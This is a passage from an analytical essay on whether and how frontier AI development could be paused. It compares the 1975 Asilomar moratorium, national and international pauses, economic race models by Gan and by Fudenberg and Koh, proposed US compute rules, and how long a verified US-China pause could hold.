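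Her examples show that restraint is common, which refutes the claim that technology can't be slowed, but they don't show that restraint is wise. If a strep A vaccine could have worked, the ban on trials may have led to many deaths. Few of her examples involve a technology that could both bring large profits within a few years and give one country a decisive advantage over the others.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

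One case on Grace's list closely resembles a pause on AI research, because scientists stopped their own work over a danger nobody had yet observed. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories complied.

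The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits. For others, researchers needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. By 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

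So a voluntary halt can hold, end on time and leave the benefits intact. But that halt was much easier to arrange than a halt on AI would be. Few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. Commercial use was still years away. Researchers could also test the precautions on a small scale, such as by checking whether weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory. A developer can't test its control over a superintelligence so safely. And the halt lasted months, whereas most of the waits in the calculations last years.

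Restraint among scientists who published their results also did nothing to stop secret work. In the same years the Soviet Union was setting up a hidden programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons, which it had promised to give up when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

### Three forms of pause

Bostrom compares three ways to pause. The leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, a government can impose a moratorium, or countries can agree on a ban.

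| Form of pause | Likely length | Risk of evasion | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader spends its lead | A few months at present | Low, since it simply ends when a rival catches up | Low, since it needs no new authority |
| Government moratorium | Longer, and it may outlast its purpose | Work may move abroad or into exempt military projects | Higher, especially if officials control the exempt projects |
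| International ban | Potentially the longest | High without close inspection, since signatories can cheat and others may not join | Close inspection could grow into global authoritarian control |

The shortest form of slowdown is also the safest, and Bostrom finds it relatively attractive, but its benefits are smallest when competition is fierce. He also thinks that officials who introduce a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to end it than politicians who came to power because of public hostility to AI.

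An international ban does have an advantage over a national moratorium. If it covers military projects and inspectors can verify that, it removes the exemption that makes a national moratorium dangerous. A smaller agreement could also work. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Neither would gain an advantage, and the agreement would be far simpler to administer than a permanent ban.

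### Why companies race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into speed is more likely to be first. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed and the danger rises.

They also find a critical market size below which companies can expect to gain from building advanced AI. Above it, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a company that drops out gives up its own chance of the prize and is still exposed to a rival's disaster. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some conditions. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that the project began by asking whether there should be one firm or many.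 A single company would face less pressure to hurry, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of the dangers of a pause.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three companies that lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen only to serve the companies' own interests, would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. All three companies would prefer that outcome, but each can gain by going faster than the others, because it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early and bears only part of the added danger. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the risk only to 54%.

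In the model, if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule for everyone. The model also implies that if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, however, companies publish late and incompletely, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

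These figures come from assumptions, including the AI Futures Project's 75%. Gan also sets the strength of the competition to be first so that companies in his model choose the speed he started from. The model can therefore show how much rivalry would explain such a race, but it can't confirm that rivalry is the cause.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that profit-seeking companies might restrain themselves. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind they study is "pacing", in which firms with equally advanced systems wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects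 the other to do.

As an invented example, suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety improves at half the top speed of development. By the paper's formula, both firms earn more from pacing together than from racing together once racing carries a danger of at least 5% a year. Lost profits alone would give them enough reason to pace, even if they cared about no one else.

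The middle range matters for the argument that restraint is impossible because AI is an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless without enforcement. But if each side prefers to slow down when the other does, the main problem is trust. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes the arms-race argument and quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 view that hopes for a safety treaty seem "fanciful". Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that either view could be right, depending on how dangerous the participants believe AI to be.

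Rival firms can't trust each other to slow down without information about each other's systems. If a firm can hide its best system for some months before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder for both to keep to a slower pace. Giving outside inspectors access to unreleased models could therefore help slow a race, even if they had no power to stop anything.

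### Rules a government could impose now

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that the American government could make companies slow down almost at once, with little preparation. Its proposal would introduce the options roughly in order of difficulty, from a temporary pause to a ceiling on risk.

Each rule leaves room for evasion. If companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, they can't train new models, but they can stockpile data for later, and their engineers can keep making existing models cheaper to run. They might also pay an outside firm to generate training data. The proposal would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies to check.

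The proposal would require companies to devote about 5% of their computing power to safety research at first, rising to perhaps 25% if the system worked. It relies on publication to discourage them from disguising capability research as safety work. A company that did this would have to publish most of the code and results, so it would be paying for research that also benefited its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

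A limit on risk targets the danger most directly. It would reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design, whereas a limit on computing power rewards neither. But somebody has to estimate the risk. Companies will press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A limit set as a fixed share of computing power is cruder but harder to abuse, because it applies to every company equally.

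Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that slowing down late, as the forecasters prefer, can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In his scenario, a monthly risk limit and a rule restricting research to older models both make the leading country's AI safer but raise the risk for the world, because they let the rival catch up when both have very capable systems. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly and cause less of this problem.

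In response to fears about China, the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy or steal. Gan's scenario partly supports this, but how long a leader could pause alone before a rival caught up depends heavily on how much the rival can do by itself. In the scenario, a rival six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it needs 12 months instead of six to catch a leader that stops. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

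### The record of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped until 1 October and Anthropic stopped for at least six weeks. These decisions show that a leading company can sometimes wait, but they are weak evidence that one could wait for years, since both delays were shorter than the few months' lead that Bostrom thinks the front-runner might have.

They also don't show whether waiting made anyone safer. Nobody measured the risk of catastrophe before and after, and a halt that ends without disaster looks the same whether or not it prevented one. Gan's race model roughly estimates the effect: if all three companies delayed by six weeks, the risk would fall from 75% to about 72%, and it would fall by less if only one did.

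Support for slowing down grew faster than any plan for doing it. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by late September. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a pause, but it did not ask for an immediate one. After Amodei published his essay calling for slower gains in capability, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, voiced support. Their statements are useful if the problem is trust, because each now knows that the others say they would slow down. But a company can easily make such a statement while training its next model at full speed.

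On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. They might also make a later agreement on speed easier, if they reliably show outsiders what each company has built.

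### How long two countries could hold a pause

The AI Futures Project's long-term proposal, "Plan A", has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres throughout.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long such a pause could last if each country would cheat whenever it would benefit. An agreement holds only if each side has time to discover a secret advance and respond. But chips accumulate during the pause, so a country that cheats later could advance faster. At the start, a rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has paused, but after two years it would need less than six. The countries must then spend more on monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

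| Conditions of the agreement | Longest the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 19 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement possible |

The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, but the mechanism is plausible. A limit on new chips would push the dates back and leave less accumulated computing power for a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. It would be expensive, because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

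Some doubt that inspections modeled on nuclear treaties would work. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for advanced AI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Gan's longest pause lasts under three years. In the earlier calculations, the best pause was eight to 29 years when safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year and the background risk was 0.1%, and two and a half to six and a half years when research cut the risk by 64% a year. A slowdown that rivals might accept could therefore be nearly long enough if safety research is very productive, but otherwise much too short.

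Governments could give themselves more options by preparing before they decide whether to pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, invest in ways to monitor chips, and learn more about what AI systems can do. It also suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are. None of these steps slows AI down, but without them a government that wanted a long halt in 2030 might have no way to check whether anyone else had stopped.
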